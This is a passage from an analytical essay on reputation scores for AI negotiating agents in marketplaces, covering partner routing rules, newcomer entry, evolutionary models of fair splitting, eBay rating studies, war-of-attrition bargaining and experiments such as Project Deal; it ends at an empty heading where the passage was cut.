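Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, saw a counterpart's reputation as a possible factor in negotiation strategy. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, reputation is a public history and trust is a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent with a high score may still fall short of the threshold for a risky job. Under the framework, agents with low trust would face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations would work with little intervention.

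The most direct use of scores is routing, or deciding which parties meet. Some evidence suggests that the choice of partner matters more than the score itself. De Jong and colleagues simulated agents playing the ultimatum game, in which one agent proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Letting agents replace their partners greatly improved their ability to reach agreement, while reputation had no convincing benefit. However, those agents had to converge on a common way of splitting, which is a different task from finding a fair seller.

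Suppose 100 buyers come to a marketplace, each willing to pay up to 100 for a machine. Three sellers' agents are available, and none will accept less than 60.

- Agent A has 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, so its score is 0.79. It sells at 80, but it won't bend on delivery dates and 40% of its talks fail.
- Agent B has 8 good reports and 2 bad ones, for a score of 0.75. It sells at 84 and closes 90% of its talks.
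- Agent C is new and has a score of 0.5. The marketplace assumes that it will perform like an average seller, with a price of 84 and a 70% chance of a deal.

A buyer's expected gain is the chance of a deal times its expected share of the surplus, multiplied here by the surplus of 40. With A, that is 0.6 × 50% × 40 = 12. With B it is 0.9 × 40% × 40 = 14.4, and with C it is 0.7 × 40% × 40 = 11.2. Four simple rules would distribute the buyers as follows:

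| Rule | Buyers sent to A | To B | To C | Buyers' total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score of 0.7, then random choice | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,320 |
| Highest score | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Random choice in proportion to score | 39 | 37 | 24 | about 1,270 |
| Highest expected gain | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,440 |

A minimum score is easy to understand, but small changes near the minimum have large effects. One more bad report would lower B's score to 0.69 and send all its buyers to A. A gains nothing from being further above the minimum, so it could become somewhat more aggressive without losing buyers.

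Ranking gives A every buyer because its score is 0.04 higher. B has only ten reports, and the standard deviation of its beta distribution is 0.12, so the data hardly show which is better. If a few reports reversed the order, all the business would move to B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests damping reputation updates so that individual failures don't set off such mass reallocation. Ranking also gives buyers the lowest total gain in this example, because the score measures how buyers judged A's conduct and doesn't count how often its talks fail.

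If sellers are chosen at random in proportion to their scores, B would lose only about two of its 37 buyers because of the extra bad report. But bad agents would still get business. If C had 10 bad reports and no good ones, its score would be 0.08 and it would still get about 5 of the 100 buyers.

Choosing by expected gain is best for the buyers if the estimates are right. The rule also avoids a problem with fairness scores, because a buyer can calculate its gain from the expected price and its own limit, without knowing the seller's limit. But the rule doesn't specifically reward fair dealing. If B sold a better machine, worth 130 to the buyer, for 105, the buyer would get only 25 of a surplus of 70. Its expected gain from B would still be 22.5, far more than from A.

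The table also applies only when each buyer gets one attempt. If buyers lose nothing when talks fail, they should try A first and then B if that fails, for an expected gain of 17.8, compared with 15.6 for the reverse order. So when failed talks lose buyers little, a seller that offers better terms but closes fewer deals can regain its advantage.

### Newcomers without a record

Under three of the four rules, C gets no buyers, so it receives no reports and its score stays at 0.5 however fairly it would have bargained.

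The marketplace can't simply give every newcomer a good score, because a newcomer may be an old agent with a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that software can create new identities easily and automatically. Under the beta system, an agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones has a score of 0.25 and could double it by starting again under another name. SPORAS, an earlier system that Huynh and colleagues used for comparison, starts everyone at the lowest possible score. This removes the advantage of changing identities, but it also makes entry harder for honest newcomers.

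Another remedy is to try unknown sellers deliberately. In FIRE's simulations, buyers chose between the best seller they knew and a random unknown one. The probability of each choice was proportional to *e*^(*G*/*T*), where *G* is the expected gain and *T* is a "temperature". For an unknown seller, buyers set *G* to the average gain from the sellers they had observed. With expected gains of 14.4 from B and 11.2 from C, a buyer would try C about 42% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 4% of the time at a temperature of 1. Because the temperature falls over time, buyers explore widely at first and later stay mostly with sellers they know.

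The market as a whole can lose fairly little from exploration. If the marketplace sent 10 of the 100 buyers to C and the rest to B, the total expected gain would drop from 1,440 to 1,408, or about 2%. The ten buyers bear that loss, but everyone else benefits from their reports. A marketplace could compensate the ten with lower fees.

The value limits in *Intelligent AI Delegation* could reduce the risk by starting a new agent on small deals and allowing larger ones as its record grows. Evidence from outside the market, such as references from elsewhere or a known owner, can also help. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account, for benefits such as an initial stake in a market. The same check could limit each person to one agent with a decent starting score.

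Newcomers can also rise too quickly. Three good reports and no bad ones give a score of 0.80, which would put C above A, which has a hundred reports. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score can prevent this, since A would then have 0.75 and C 0.64. This protects buyers from lucky beginners, but honest newcomers have to wait longer to reach the top.

### When a few agents get all the business

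Ranking can entrench an early lead. If A gets all 100 buyers, the marketplace collects 100 more reports about A and none about B or C, so it may never have the evidence to show that B was better. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of agents, describes a similar loop. Honest work raises an agent's reputation, which raises its pay. The agent can invest the money in better capabilities, qualify for more valuable work and raise its reputation further. Agents can't buy reputation directly in this system, but those that start ahead can still widen their lead.

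The loop is meant to reward honesty, and some concentration is reasonable if the leading agents really are better. But buyers may lose track of what other agents would accept, and a buyer who no longer knows whether B would settle near 84 is in a weaker bargaining position when A raises its price.

Several sellers stay active when buyers choose among them at random, with probability proportional to score. Reserving some buyers for agents with few recent reports also keeps several sellers active. Forgetting old reports helps a little too, because it caps the leader's score and makes a long history count for less.

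### One score for everyone or one for each buyer

A global score gives every buyer the same number for a seller. It is easy to calculate and check, but using it means assuming that the seller treats everyone alike and that all buyers want the same thing. Jøsang and Ismail say that no reputation is objective, because it always reflects the views of those who gave the feedback.

A global score can miss that a provider serves some buyers better than others. In FIRE's simulations, the quality of a provider's service depended partly on its distance from the buyer. SPORAS pooled all the ratings, and after ten rounds it used an average of about 16 in each evaluation, against about 3 for FIRE. Buyers using FIRE still gained more on their tenth purchase, an average of 5.53 against 3.62, because FIRE gave more weight to each buyer's own experience.

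Ramji and colleagues tested personalised scores on real payments between AI agents and online services. To score providers for a buyer, they look at the other customers of the providers that the buyer already pays, and at where else those customers spend money. In a simple version, each of these customers counts only up to the amount it has in common with the buyer. If the buyer has spent 10 with a provider and another customer has spent 4 there and 50 with a new provider, the link adds 4 to the new provider's score. One of the personalised scores ranked a buyer's next new provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by total number of customers.

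This test measured which provider a buyer would choose, but the chosen provider may still treat the buyer badly. These personalised scores also can't help a buyer that hasn't paid anyone yet, and they leave out providers with no link to the buyer's existing ones. They may weaken the penalty for aggressive dealing, because a seller that overcharges one buyer would lose standing mainly with buyers connected to that buyer. With a global score, it would lose standing with every buyer.

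### Fair in small deals, aggressive in large ones

A single score can also hide differences between kinds of deals. Suppose a seller has 40 good reports from sales worth 10 each, and 1 good report and 4 bad ones from sales worth 1,000 each. Its combined score is 0.89, but its score on the large sales alone is 0.29.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions. If weight is proportional to value, the 40 small sales together count as only 0.4 of a report and the seller's score drops to 0.32. The lower score is a good guide for a buyer planning a large purchase, but it is unfair to the seller when someone wants to buy something for 10.

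Separate scores avoid this problem. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing an agent separately for each type of obligation, because its behavior under similar obligations is the best evidence of how it will behave. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes giving agents that do software work a separate "reputation card" for each context, since skill at one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. A negotiating agent might have separate cards for different price ranges or types of goods.

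Splitting an agent's record across more cards leaves less evidence on each. The seller's score of 0.29 on large sales rests on five reports, and it would be a newcomer again on a new type of good. A partial solution is to start a new card from the agent's record elsewhere instead of from 0.5. TRAVOS allows such starting beliefs when direct evidence is scarce. The borrowed record should count as only a few reports, or the seller's 40 fair sales at 10 would again hide how it bargains at 1,000.

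## Why fair dealers might win more business, and when they would not

When scores send buyers to the sellers that offer them most, a fair seller gets more business but earns less on each deal. Fair dealing pays when

(deals won by a fair agent) × (its share of each) > (deals won by an aggressive agent) × (its share of each)

Suppose each deal creates a surplus of 100. An aggressive agent takes 70 and closes 60% of its negotiations, so it averages 42 per negotiation. A fair agent takes 50 and closes 90%, so it averages 45. The fair agent earns slightly more, even without a record of past deals. But if the aggressive agent closed 65% of its negotiations, it would average 45.5 and earn more than the fair agent.

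A record adds a second penalty by reducing how many buyers come to the aggressive agent. If routing halves its invitations, its average falls from 42 to 21 for each invitation it used to get. A more persuasive agent that took 70 per deal and closed 80% of its negotiations would average 56, so it would have to lose about 20% of its invitations before fair dealing was more profitable.

An agent that lowers its share of the surplus from 70% to 50% needs 40% more deals to earn the same total, while one that goes from 55% to 50% needs only 10% more. A small loss of business is therefore enough to make mild aggression less profitable than an even split. But a record is less likely to reveal mild aggression, because outsiders rarely know how large the surplus was.

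### A larger share now or more business later

An agent with a good record can also exploit it once, by taking an extra gain *g* from the current deal and accepting a loss *L* in every later round. Let *d* be the value of the next round relative to this one, a number between 0 and 1 that also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. The future loss is then worth *Ld* + *Ld*² + *Ld*³ and so on, which adds up to *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint pays if

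*L* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

If the fair agent takes 70 from one deal instead of 50, *g* is 20. It normally averages 45 per invitation, so if it loses one invitation in nine because of the bad report, *L* is 5. Restraint is then worthwhile only if *d* is at least 0.8. At 0.7, the future loss is worth less than 12, and the agent does better by taking the 20.

The formula assumes that the loss never ends and that the deal always gets recorded. If old reports fade and each round's loss is 90% of the one before, *d* must be at least 0.87. If the loss is permanent but only half of such deals get recorded, *d* must be at least 0.89.

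### How partner choice can lead to even splits

Evolutionary biologists have used a similar argument to explain why people share fairly. An individual playing tit-for-tat tries to change a partner's behaviour, but under partner choice, as *Free to choose* explains, they can respond to a bad split by finding someone else.

In a single ultimatum game, a self-interested responder should accept any positive offer, so the proposer can keep almost everything. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) describes an earlier model by André and Baumard in which a responder who refuses can look for another partner. Each player in a new pair is equally likely to be the proposer, so a player can expect half of the next surplus on average, whatever the customary split. If delay multiplies the value of that half by δ, the responder will accept only offers of at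 least δ/2, even if neither player cares about fairness. For a surplus of 100, that minimum is 45 when δ is 0.9 but only 25 when δ is 0.5.

Debove, Baumard and André tested whether this still works when some players always have more bargaining power. In their main simulations, half the players were strong, and a strong player always made the offer when it met a weak one. Players who accumulated more left more offspring, who inherited their offers and minimum demands. Strong players' offers to weak ones started at zero and rose to nearly half over thousands of generations when players met new partners quickly and partnerships lasted a long time. Offers stayed very low when finding a partner was slow and partnerships were brief.

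A weak player can hold out because it may next meet another weak player, from whom it can expect half, so its best alternative matters more than its average one. Near-equal splits still evolved when only 5% of players were weak, and in populations as small as 50.

That robustness depends on players losing little while they search for a partner. In the simplified mathematical version of the model, if half the players are weak and waiting reduces the next payoff by 10%, a strong player has to offer a weak one about 41 out of 100. If only 5% are weak, about 16 is enough. With the same 5%, the offer rises back to about 42 if waiting reduces the next payoff by only 1%.

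Debove and colleagues note that an offer in their model can also represent a proposer's public reputation. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) uses that interpretation. In a population of 500, some individuals produced twice as much as others, and each could see how a potential partner would divide their joint output before agreeing to work together. When partners were easy to find, equally productive partners split the output evenly, while less productive partners ended up giving more productive ones two-thirds, the share they had contributed. When partners were hard to find, whoever controlled the division kept most of the output.

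So an agent that contributes more might take more than half without losing partners, and a score that marks down every unequal split would penalise it unfairly. But in a sale, it is hard to say who contributed what, because the surplus disappears if either side walks away. The model also assumes that everyone knows each partner's reputation correctly and leaves out how reputations form.

### What learning agents and people do

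Software that learns is quite different from populations that evolve over thousands of generations. De Jong and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Chiang in which fair strategies could become dominant once players were free to choose preferred partners. In De Jong and colleagues' own simulations, agents learned by repeatedly dividing 10 units. When agents could replace their partners, and 10% of the population always offered 4.5 and refused anything less, the others learned to offer about 4.5 too. Without those fixed agents, offers fell to the minimum even though agents could still change partners. This was partly because the learning method lowered offers more readily than it raised them. Still, the result suggests that being free to change partners helps little if no fair partners are available.

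The reasons reputation didn't help in these simulations also matter in real markets. With 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received were about agents it was connected to. It had to assume the population average for the rest of its possible partners. When agents could also drop partners because of reports, they switched about twice as often but didn't reach agreement any more often. Each agent had few partners and would soon have learned the same things by playing them.

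There is some direct evidence that people prefer fair partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (2016), Raihani and Barclay offered people a choice between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. People put fairness first, especially when wealth was likely to change. They typically chose the richer of two equally fair partners.

Letting people choose their partners can, however, make outcomes less equal, because those with more to offer make more attractive partners. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, giving 336 participants different endowments and levels of productivity.

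The models also depend on players switching between proposing and responding, whereas most buyers in a market stay buyers. Debove and colleagues contrast their model with others in which each side has a fixed role and supply and demand determine the terms. If ten sellers with identical machines compete for five buyers, the price should fall below the even split of 80, towards the sellers' limit of 60. With five sellers and ten buyers, it should rise towards 100.

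DeScioli (2013) makes a related objection to the evolutionary theory, which implies that supply and demand determine what people consider fair, even though people often think competitive prices are unfair. In practice, a seller that charges 80 while others charge 62 will lose buyers even if its record shows only equal splits.

### What eBay's ratings show

Records affect trade in real markets. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked sellers on eBay and found that when a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. If each rate lasted four weeks, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would end up with about 72 instead of 122. At those volumes, a seller taking 70 from each deal would earn less per week than one taking 50.

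Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect. In the discounting condition, *L* is smaller for a seller that already has a bad mark, so that seller has less reason to hold back. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and they received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. This evidence is observational, so some of the fall in sales may have come from sellers who were already neglecting their business.

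*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoids that problem with an experiment. A postcard dealer with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative sold matched lots under his established name and seven new ones, with the lots assigned at random. He gave the same service throughout, so only the reputation and the look of the listing differed. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more under the established name. He sold 63% of the lots under that name and 56% under the new ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

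In a smaller test with 35 pairs, one or two negative ratings didn't measurably affect what buyers would pay the new sellers. This seems to conflict with the drop that Cabral and Hortacsu found, but a test that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and its sellers had fewer than 20 positive ratings each, so they had little reputation to lose.

Neither study shows that generous bargaining attracts business. The ratings measure honest delivery, since bids set the price in an eBay auction and the complaints that Resnick and colleagues mention are about slow shipping, misdescribed goods and sellers who took the money and sent nothing.

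A reliable seller can recover the cost of its reliability by charging more. On a machine priced at 80, a premium of 8.1% would add about 6.5 to the seller's gain of 20. A seller known for low prices can't charge such a premium without giving up those low prices, so its reward has to come from extra sales. An agent that lowers its share from 70 to 50 needs 40% more deals to earn the same total, but the established dealer sold only about one-eighth more lots than the newcomers.

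### When buyers have few alternatives or none

In the theory, an aggressive agent loses business because its counterparties have better options. *Towards an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity* (Al-Ubaydli, Gneezy and colleagues, 2010) describes a laboratory market in which workers had no better option. In each round, three managers picked from five workers, and the two workers not picked lost 25 points, which was worse than working for an unkind manager. A manager could treat a worker kindly, which reduced the manager's own earnings, or unkindly, which raised them by 15 points. The worker could then give up 5 points to raise or lower the manager's earnings by 20.

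Managers kept the same identity throughout, but workers' records followed them from round to round in only some sessions. In those sessions, workers rewarded kind treatment 84% of the time, compared with 51% in the other sessions, and punished unkind treatment 34% of the time, compared with 53%. They had an incentive to behave this way, because workers who had rewarded kindness were about 36 percentage points more likely to be chosen again, and those who had punished unkindness were about 25 points less likely.

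The managers' records were visible too, but workers couldn't turn a manager down. Even when workers' records followed them, managers chose the unkind option in 99 of 195 cases. The records influenced the workers, who had to compete for places, and may have made them less willing to resist bad treatment. A marketplace with many buyers and few sellers could have the same effect on buyers' agents if it published scores for both sides.

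Even a few alternatives can be enough, though. In the simulations by Debove and colleagues, weak players did well even when other weak players were scarce, as long as they could find one easily. Similarly, if one competitor reliably sells the machine for about 80, every buyer it can serve has a reason to refuse a price of 95.

If the seller is a true monopolist, the buyer can use the seller's reputation score to learn what to expect, but has no other seller to choose.

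A supplier's record may still matter to a buyer who does not yet depend on that supplier. A factory about to design its production line around one supplier's machines can look up how that supplier has treated customers who were already tied to it. The factory can still choose a different design, so the supplier has to compete. A public record of high prices may also attract new competitors. Neither helps a buyer who is already committed. A price cap or some other outside rule is likely to help that buyer more than a reputation score.

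### When looking elsewhere costs too much

Suppose a fair seller offers the machine at 80, but finding and checking that seller costs the buyer 12. An aggressive seller can then charge up to 92 without losing the buyer, even though it did nothing to create the search cost. If the search costs 15 or more, the aggressive seller can charge 95.

AI agents should make much of this search easier, since they can contact many sellers at once. A record saves further effort if it shows the buyer typical prices without having to negotiate with each seller. But the buyer still has to verify a new seller's identity and connect to its payment system, and could miss a deadline. Reports about sellers the buyer can't reach don't help, which was part of the problem in the simulations by de Jong and colleagues.

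Looking for a fairer seller may not be worthwhile for very small purchases, even when searching is easy. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions under which an agent benefits from being demanding about partners. The agent must have enough opportunities to refuse one partner and still meet a better one, and cooperation must last long enough for a poor partner to cause significant losses. A buyer's agent that pays one cent for a piece of data gains almost nothing by looking for a fairer seller. But if it buys the same data a million times, it should treat the choice of supplier as one large deal.

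### When deals are rare

An agent that sells every hour can easily meet the discounting condition, because its next deal is worth almost as much as its current one. Someone who sells a house or a company will find it much harder. If a dollar a year from now is worth 95 cents today, five years between deals gives a *d* of about 0.77, which is below the 0.8 required in the earlier example even if the seller is certain to return.

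If buyers share what they know, how often each one trades matters little. A family may buy one house in twenty years, but the agent that sells it may negotiate a hundred sales a year for different owners. If the record belongs to the agent, it can affect another deal within days. An owner who wants the highest price for this one house has no later deals to protect, so the owner and the agent may disagree about how hard to push.

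A shortage of willing partners also makes it harder for an agent to learn which strategy works best. In another part of their study, Ecoffet and colleagues trained simulated agents to choose one partner for a joint task. The best strategy was to invest heavily and accept only a partner who did the same. The researchers then added more partners who would never cooperate, but lengthened the search so that an agent could still expect to meet about 100 willing ones. As willing partners became rarer, a widely used learning method that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps had trouble finding the best strategy, but an evolutionary method was unaffected. The agents were small neural networks built for this one task, so language models might cope better. Even so, an agent trained mostly on failed encounters may never learn that being a good partner would have served it better.

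### When fair sellers have no capacity left

Suppose 100 buyers each want a machine. A fair seller charges 80 but has only 40 machines, so the other 60 buyers go to an aggressive seller who charges 95. The fair seller gains 20 per machine, or 800 in total, and the aggressive one gains 35 per machine, or 2,100 in total, even though every buyer consulted the record and preferred the fair seller.

Simulations can easily hide this problem if they don't limit how many partners an agent can serve. De Jong and colleagues set no such limit, and when only 10% of their agents were fixed to play fairly, one agent in a population of 100 was connected to 70 others. In the 2015 model by Debove and colleagues, partners were unavailable while they worked together, often for a long time. But near-equal splits evolved when individuals could still find another partner quickly, which buyers can't do if the only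 fair seller has sold out.

The longer the fair seller stays sold out, the more the aggressive one can charge. If waiting for the next delivery reduces the buyer's gain of 20 by 10%, to 18, the buyer should refuse to pay more than 82 today. If a longer wait reduces it to 6, the buyer will pay up to 94. A fair seller that can take reservations and deliver soon can therefore protect buyers even while it is sold out. Negotiating agents are easy to copy, so a fair seller of purely digital services might expand almost at once. A fair seller of machines needs more stock, and its low prices leave it less money to buy that stock.

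A shortage of stock also weakens the seller's own reason to be fair. The comparison of 42 with 45 assumed that every additional deal was worth having. An agent with only ten items to sell and 100 interested buyers can ask for 70 from each deal, still sell all ten and earn 700, while a fair agent would earn 500. Even if its reputation halved its invitations to 50, a closing rate of 60% would give it 30 willing buyers. It would have to lose more than four-fifths of its invitations before it had trouble selling all ten.

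## When a reputation for toughness pays

A record of aggressive deals can lose an agent business, but it can also win the agent concessions. If a buyer sees that a seller has never sold a machine for less than 84, the buyer may stop arguing and pay 84.

People work hard to convince the other side that they can't retreat. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, describe union officials who raise expectations of a pay rise so high that they would look incompetent if they settled for less. Politicians announce "red lines" before treaty talks, and salespeople say they can't agree to a discount without asking the manager. An AI agent may really be unable to retreat, since its principal can program it to reject any price below 84. But any agent can say that it has such instructions, so the counterparty has to decide whether to believe it.

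### Imitating a stubborn negotiator

In 2000, the economists Abreu and Gul modeled this problem as two parties dividing a surplus. A few negotiators are obstinate, meaning they demand a fixed share and never accept less. The rest are ordinary and would rather take a smaller share than wait forever, but neither side can tell which kind it faces. Both sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they make the deal. If not, each side waits for the other to give in, and the deal loses value for both as time passes.

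An ordinary party does best by making a demand an obstinate one would make. Any other demand would reveal that it is ordinary, and its opponent could then hold out for nearly everything. This imitation makes a tough demand only weak evidence of toughness. Suppose 5% of sellers always insist on 60% of the surplus and half of the other sellers copy them. Out of 1,000 sellers, 50 obstinate ones and 475 imitators make the demand, so a buyer who hears it has a 50/525 chance, or about 9.5%, of facing an obstinate seller.

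Now suppose the buyer also demands 60%, and the same 9.5% applies to it. On the machine with a surplus of 40, the seller asks for 84 and the buyer offers 76. Whoever gives in gains 16 and the other gains 24. This is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides but each waits for the other to yield.

How quickly the two sides yield depends on how much they lose by waiting. Suppose a deal loses 5% of its value each day. A party that waits one more day gives up about 0.8, which is 5% of the 16 it could have had by yielding at once. If the other side yields that day, the party gains an extra 8. The expected gain from waiting therefore equals the loss when the other side has a 10% chance of yielding each day. If the chance were higher, the party would wait, and if it were lower, the party would yield immediately. The only stable pattern is for each side to yield at an unpredictable time,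 with a 10% chance each day.

For any pair of demands, a party that demands a share α from one that demands β yields at the rate

λ = *r*(1 − α) / (α + β − 1)

where *r* is the cost of delay. Here that is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.1.

Holding out builds a reputation for obstinacy, because ordinary parties give in over time and obstinate ones never do. If the chance that a party is obstinate starts at π, it grows to π*e*^(λ*t*) after *t* days and reaches 100% after −ln(π)/λ days. If it starts at 9.5%, that takes about 23.5 days, and by then every ordinary party has given in. Half of these disputes end within 3.5 days. About 1% never end, because both sides are obstinate.

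This imitation wastes part of the surplus. An ordinary agent in the dispute can expect to gain only 16, the amount it would get by yielding at once, whereas both agents would have gained 20 by agreeing on 80 at the start. If delay reduced the gains by 1% a day instead of 5%, the agents would hold out five times as long and waste the same share of the surplus.

### What a record adds to the model

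In the model, a reputation grows within a single negotiation. An agent's record of earlier refusals matters because it can raise the other party's initial estimate of how likely the agent is to be obstinate.

Suppose that probability, judged from each side's record, is 20% for the seller and 5% for the buyer. At 10% a day, the seller needs 16 days to become fully convincing and the buyer needs 30. An ordinary buyer has no reason to continue once it is certain that the seller won't move, so all ordinary buyers must have yielded by day 16. Yielding at 10% a day is too slow for that, so the rest must yield at the start, and the probability of an immediate concession is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. The seller's expected gain rises from 16 to 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 16 = 22, and the buyer's stays at 16.

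A seller with a 20% chance of being obstinate, which most people would call a fairly weak reputation, gets its way immediately three times out of four. This result depends on how its reputation compares with the buyer's. If both had a 20% chance of being obstinate, neither would get an immediate concession.

In the model, a seller gains much more from holding firm on a moderate demand than on a greedy one. Suppose the seller asks for 90% of the surplus, a price of 96, while the buyer still offers 76, and each has a 10% chance of being obstinate. The buyer would gain only 4 by giving in, so it loses almost nothing by waiting. The formula gives a yielding rate of 1% a day for the seller and 4% for the buyer, so the buyer's reputation for holding out grows four times as fast. To make up the difference, the seller now has to give in at once about 82% of the time.

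Embrey and colleagues tested the model in the laboratory by having people bargain in pairs, with some obstinate computer players among them. In one set of experiments, subjects could demand any share, and the researchers varied only whether the computer players were present. When they were, some subjects copied the computer players' demand, as the theory predicts. Others asked from the start for only what that demand would leave them, so they reached agreement immediately.

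The subjects also made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than the theory predicts. The researchers suspected that people weren't sure what kinds of stubborn opponent they might meet, so they ran more experiments in which they made sure everyone knew. Behaviour moved closer to the predictions, but subjects still favoured the more aggressive demands and still waited too long. This suggests that in a market of agents, visible success by a few immovable agents would attract imitators, and standoffs could waste even more than the 20% in the example.

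### Refusing low offers

An agent can be known for firmness without ever making a greedy demand. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) shows how such a reputation can lead to fair deals. In the paper's simulated population, players sometimes propose a split and sometimes respond to one. Each player has a usual offer and a minimum it will accept, and the strategies of successful players spread.

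If proposers know nothing about a responder's past, refusing a low offer only loses the responder money, and offers fall towards zero. But if a proposer can learn that a responder once accepted less than the proposer usually offers, the proposer cuts the offer to match. Accepting a bad deal now therefore lowers what the responder gets later. If enough proposers have this information, both the offers and the minimums responders accept evolve towards an even split.

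A simple version with the machine shows how many sellers must know a buyer's record for toughness to pay. Suppose sellers ask for 95, which leaves the buyer 5, but ask for 80 if they know the buyer refuses 95. A buyer that accepts every price gains 5 each time. One that refuses 95 gains 20 from each seller that knows its record and nothing from the others. Refusing earns more in the long run if more than a quarter of sellers know the record.

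People appear to use this kind of information. Embrey and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Falk and others in which a responder's reputation was their recent history of accepting and rejecting offers. This history changed the outcomes, mainly by making proposers less uncertain about the lowest offer the responder would accept.

Firm refusal and greed can look the same in a badly designed record. If a buyer turns down a price of 99 and the seller insists on it, both end up with one failed negotiation. A marketplace that counts only failures will lower both scores, and the buyer will learn to accept bad prices to protect its standing. This is another reason to log the offers as well as the outcomes.

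The players in this model also can't choose their partners. In an open marketplace, a seller that hopes to get 95 could use the record to find buyers who have paid such prices and avoid the firm ones. Firm buyers would receive fewer offers, but they would have refused most of the missing ones anyway. The most aggressive sellers would focus on buyers with a record of giving in.

### What toughness earns without a record

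In most experiments with AI agents, the agents cannot look up how a counterparty behaved in earlier deals. These experiments therefore show how much an agent earns by being tough before reputation adds to that gain or reduces it. The results vary considerably, partly because the experiments define toughness differently.

In Project Deal, the office marketplace mentioned at the start, Anthropic let its employees tell their agents how to bargain. One asked their agent to negotiate hard and open with low bids. Another pointed out that the agent would be dealing with coworkers, so "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Claude, the company's model, then read all the interviews and judged which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining.

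The instructions made little difference. Aggressive sellers' items were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The items that sold went for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had told their agents to ask for about $26 more on average. After adjusting for that, the gain was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that prompting strategies do affect agents' performance.

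The model behind the agent mattered more. In two of four parallel runs of the market, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

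The fairness ratings show that people with weaker agents hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. If a marketplace had built reputation scores from these ratings, the stronger negotiator would have kept a reputation for fairness while getting better prices. However, Anthropic describes no ratings or scores that followed agents from one deal to the next. The agents haggled in shared Slack channels, so they may have been able to read one another's earlier messages, and the employees had their own reputations to protect.

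Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their taste in reading. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the researchers test how well the agent understood its principal. The agents put 61% of book pairs in the same order as their principals, compared with 50% for guessing. The markets fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded.

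The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Anthropic did not vary the agents' earlier conduct. Both projects suggest that a principal is unlikely to gain much by telling an agent to be tough. They don't show that tough bargaining itself is useless, because an agent told to be aggressive may still bargain much like the others.

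### Warm agents and dominant agents

Instructions did matter in a much larger experiment. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote detailed prompts for negotiating agents. The agents played 180,098 negotiations, some over a single price and others over contracts with several terms. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and on dominance (assertive and forceful pursuit of the agent's own needs). A prompt could score high on both.

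Dominant agents took more of the value when they bargained over price, even counting failed negotiations. Warm agents also did better than cold ones on price, and they earned more points and created more joint value in contracts with several terms.

Among completed deals in the contract negotiations, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, but they made up for their worse terms by reaching agreement more often. Dominant agents earned more points than submissive ones in completed deals, but they had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for readers at MIT's business school, that aggressive agents could sometimes get strong terms but were also more likely to drive talks into an impasse.

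This is the trade-off between the share of each deal and the number of deals, and it appeared even without reputations. The competition couldn't show how much an agent also loses by scaring off future partners, because every agent met every other agent twice, however domineering or warm it was. Counterparts rated how each negotiation had left them feeling, and warm agents scored higher. But Vaccaro and colleagues used those ratings to judge the entries and describe no way for later counterparts to see them. If a marketplace had used the ratings to match agents, warm agents would presumably have gained more.

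Warmth is also different from generosity. An agent can ask questions, thank its counterparty and still insist on 84. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for signs that combining warmth with dominance changed the effect of either and found none, so an agent might keep some of the benefit of both.

### High opening offers and quick concessions

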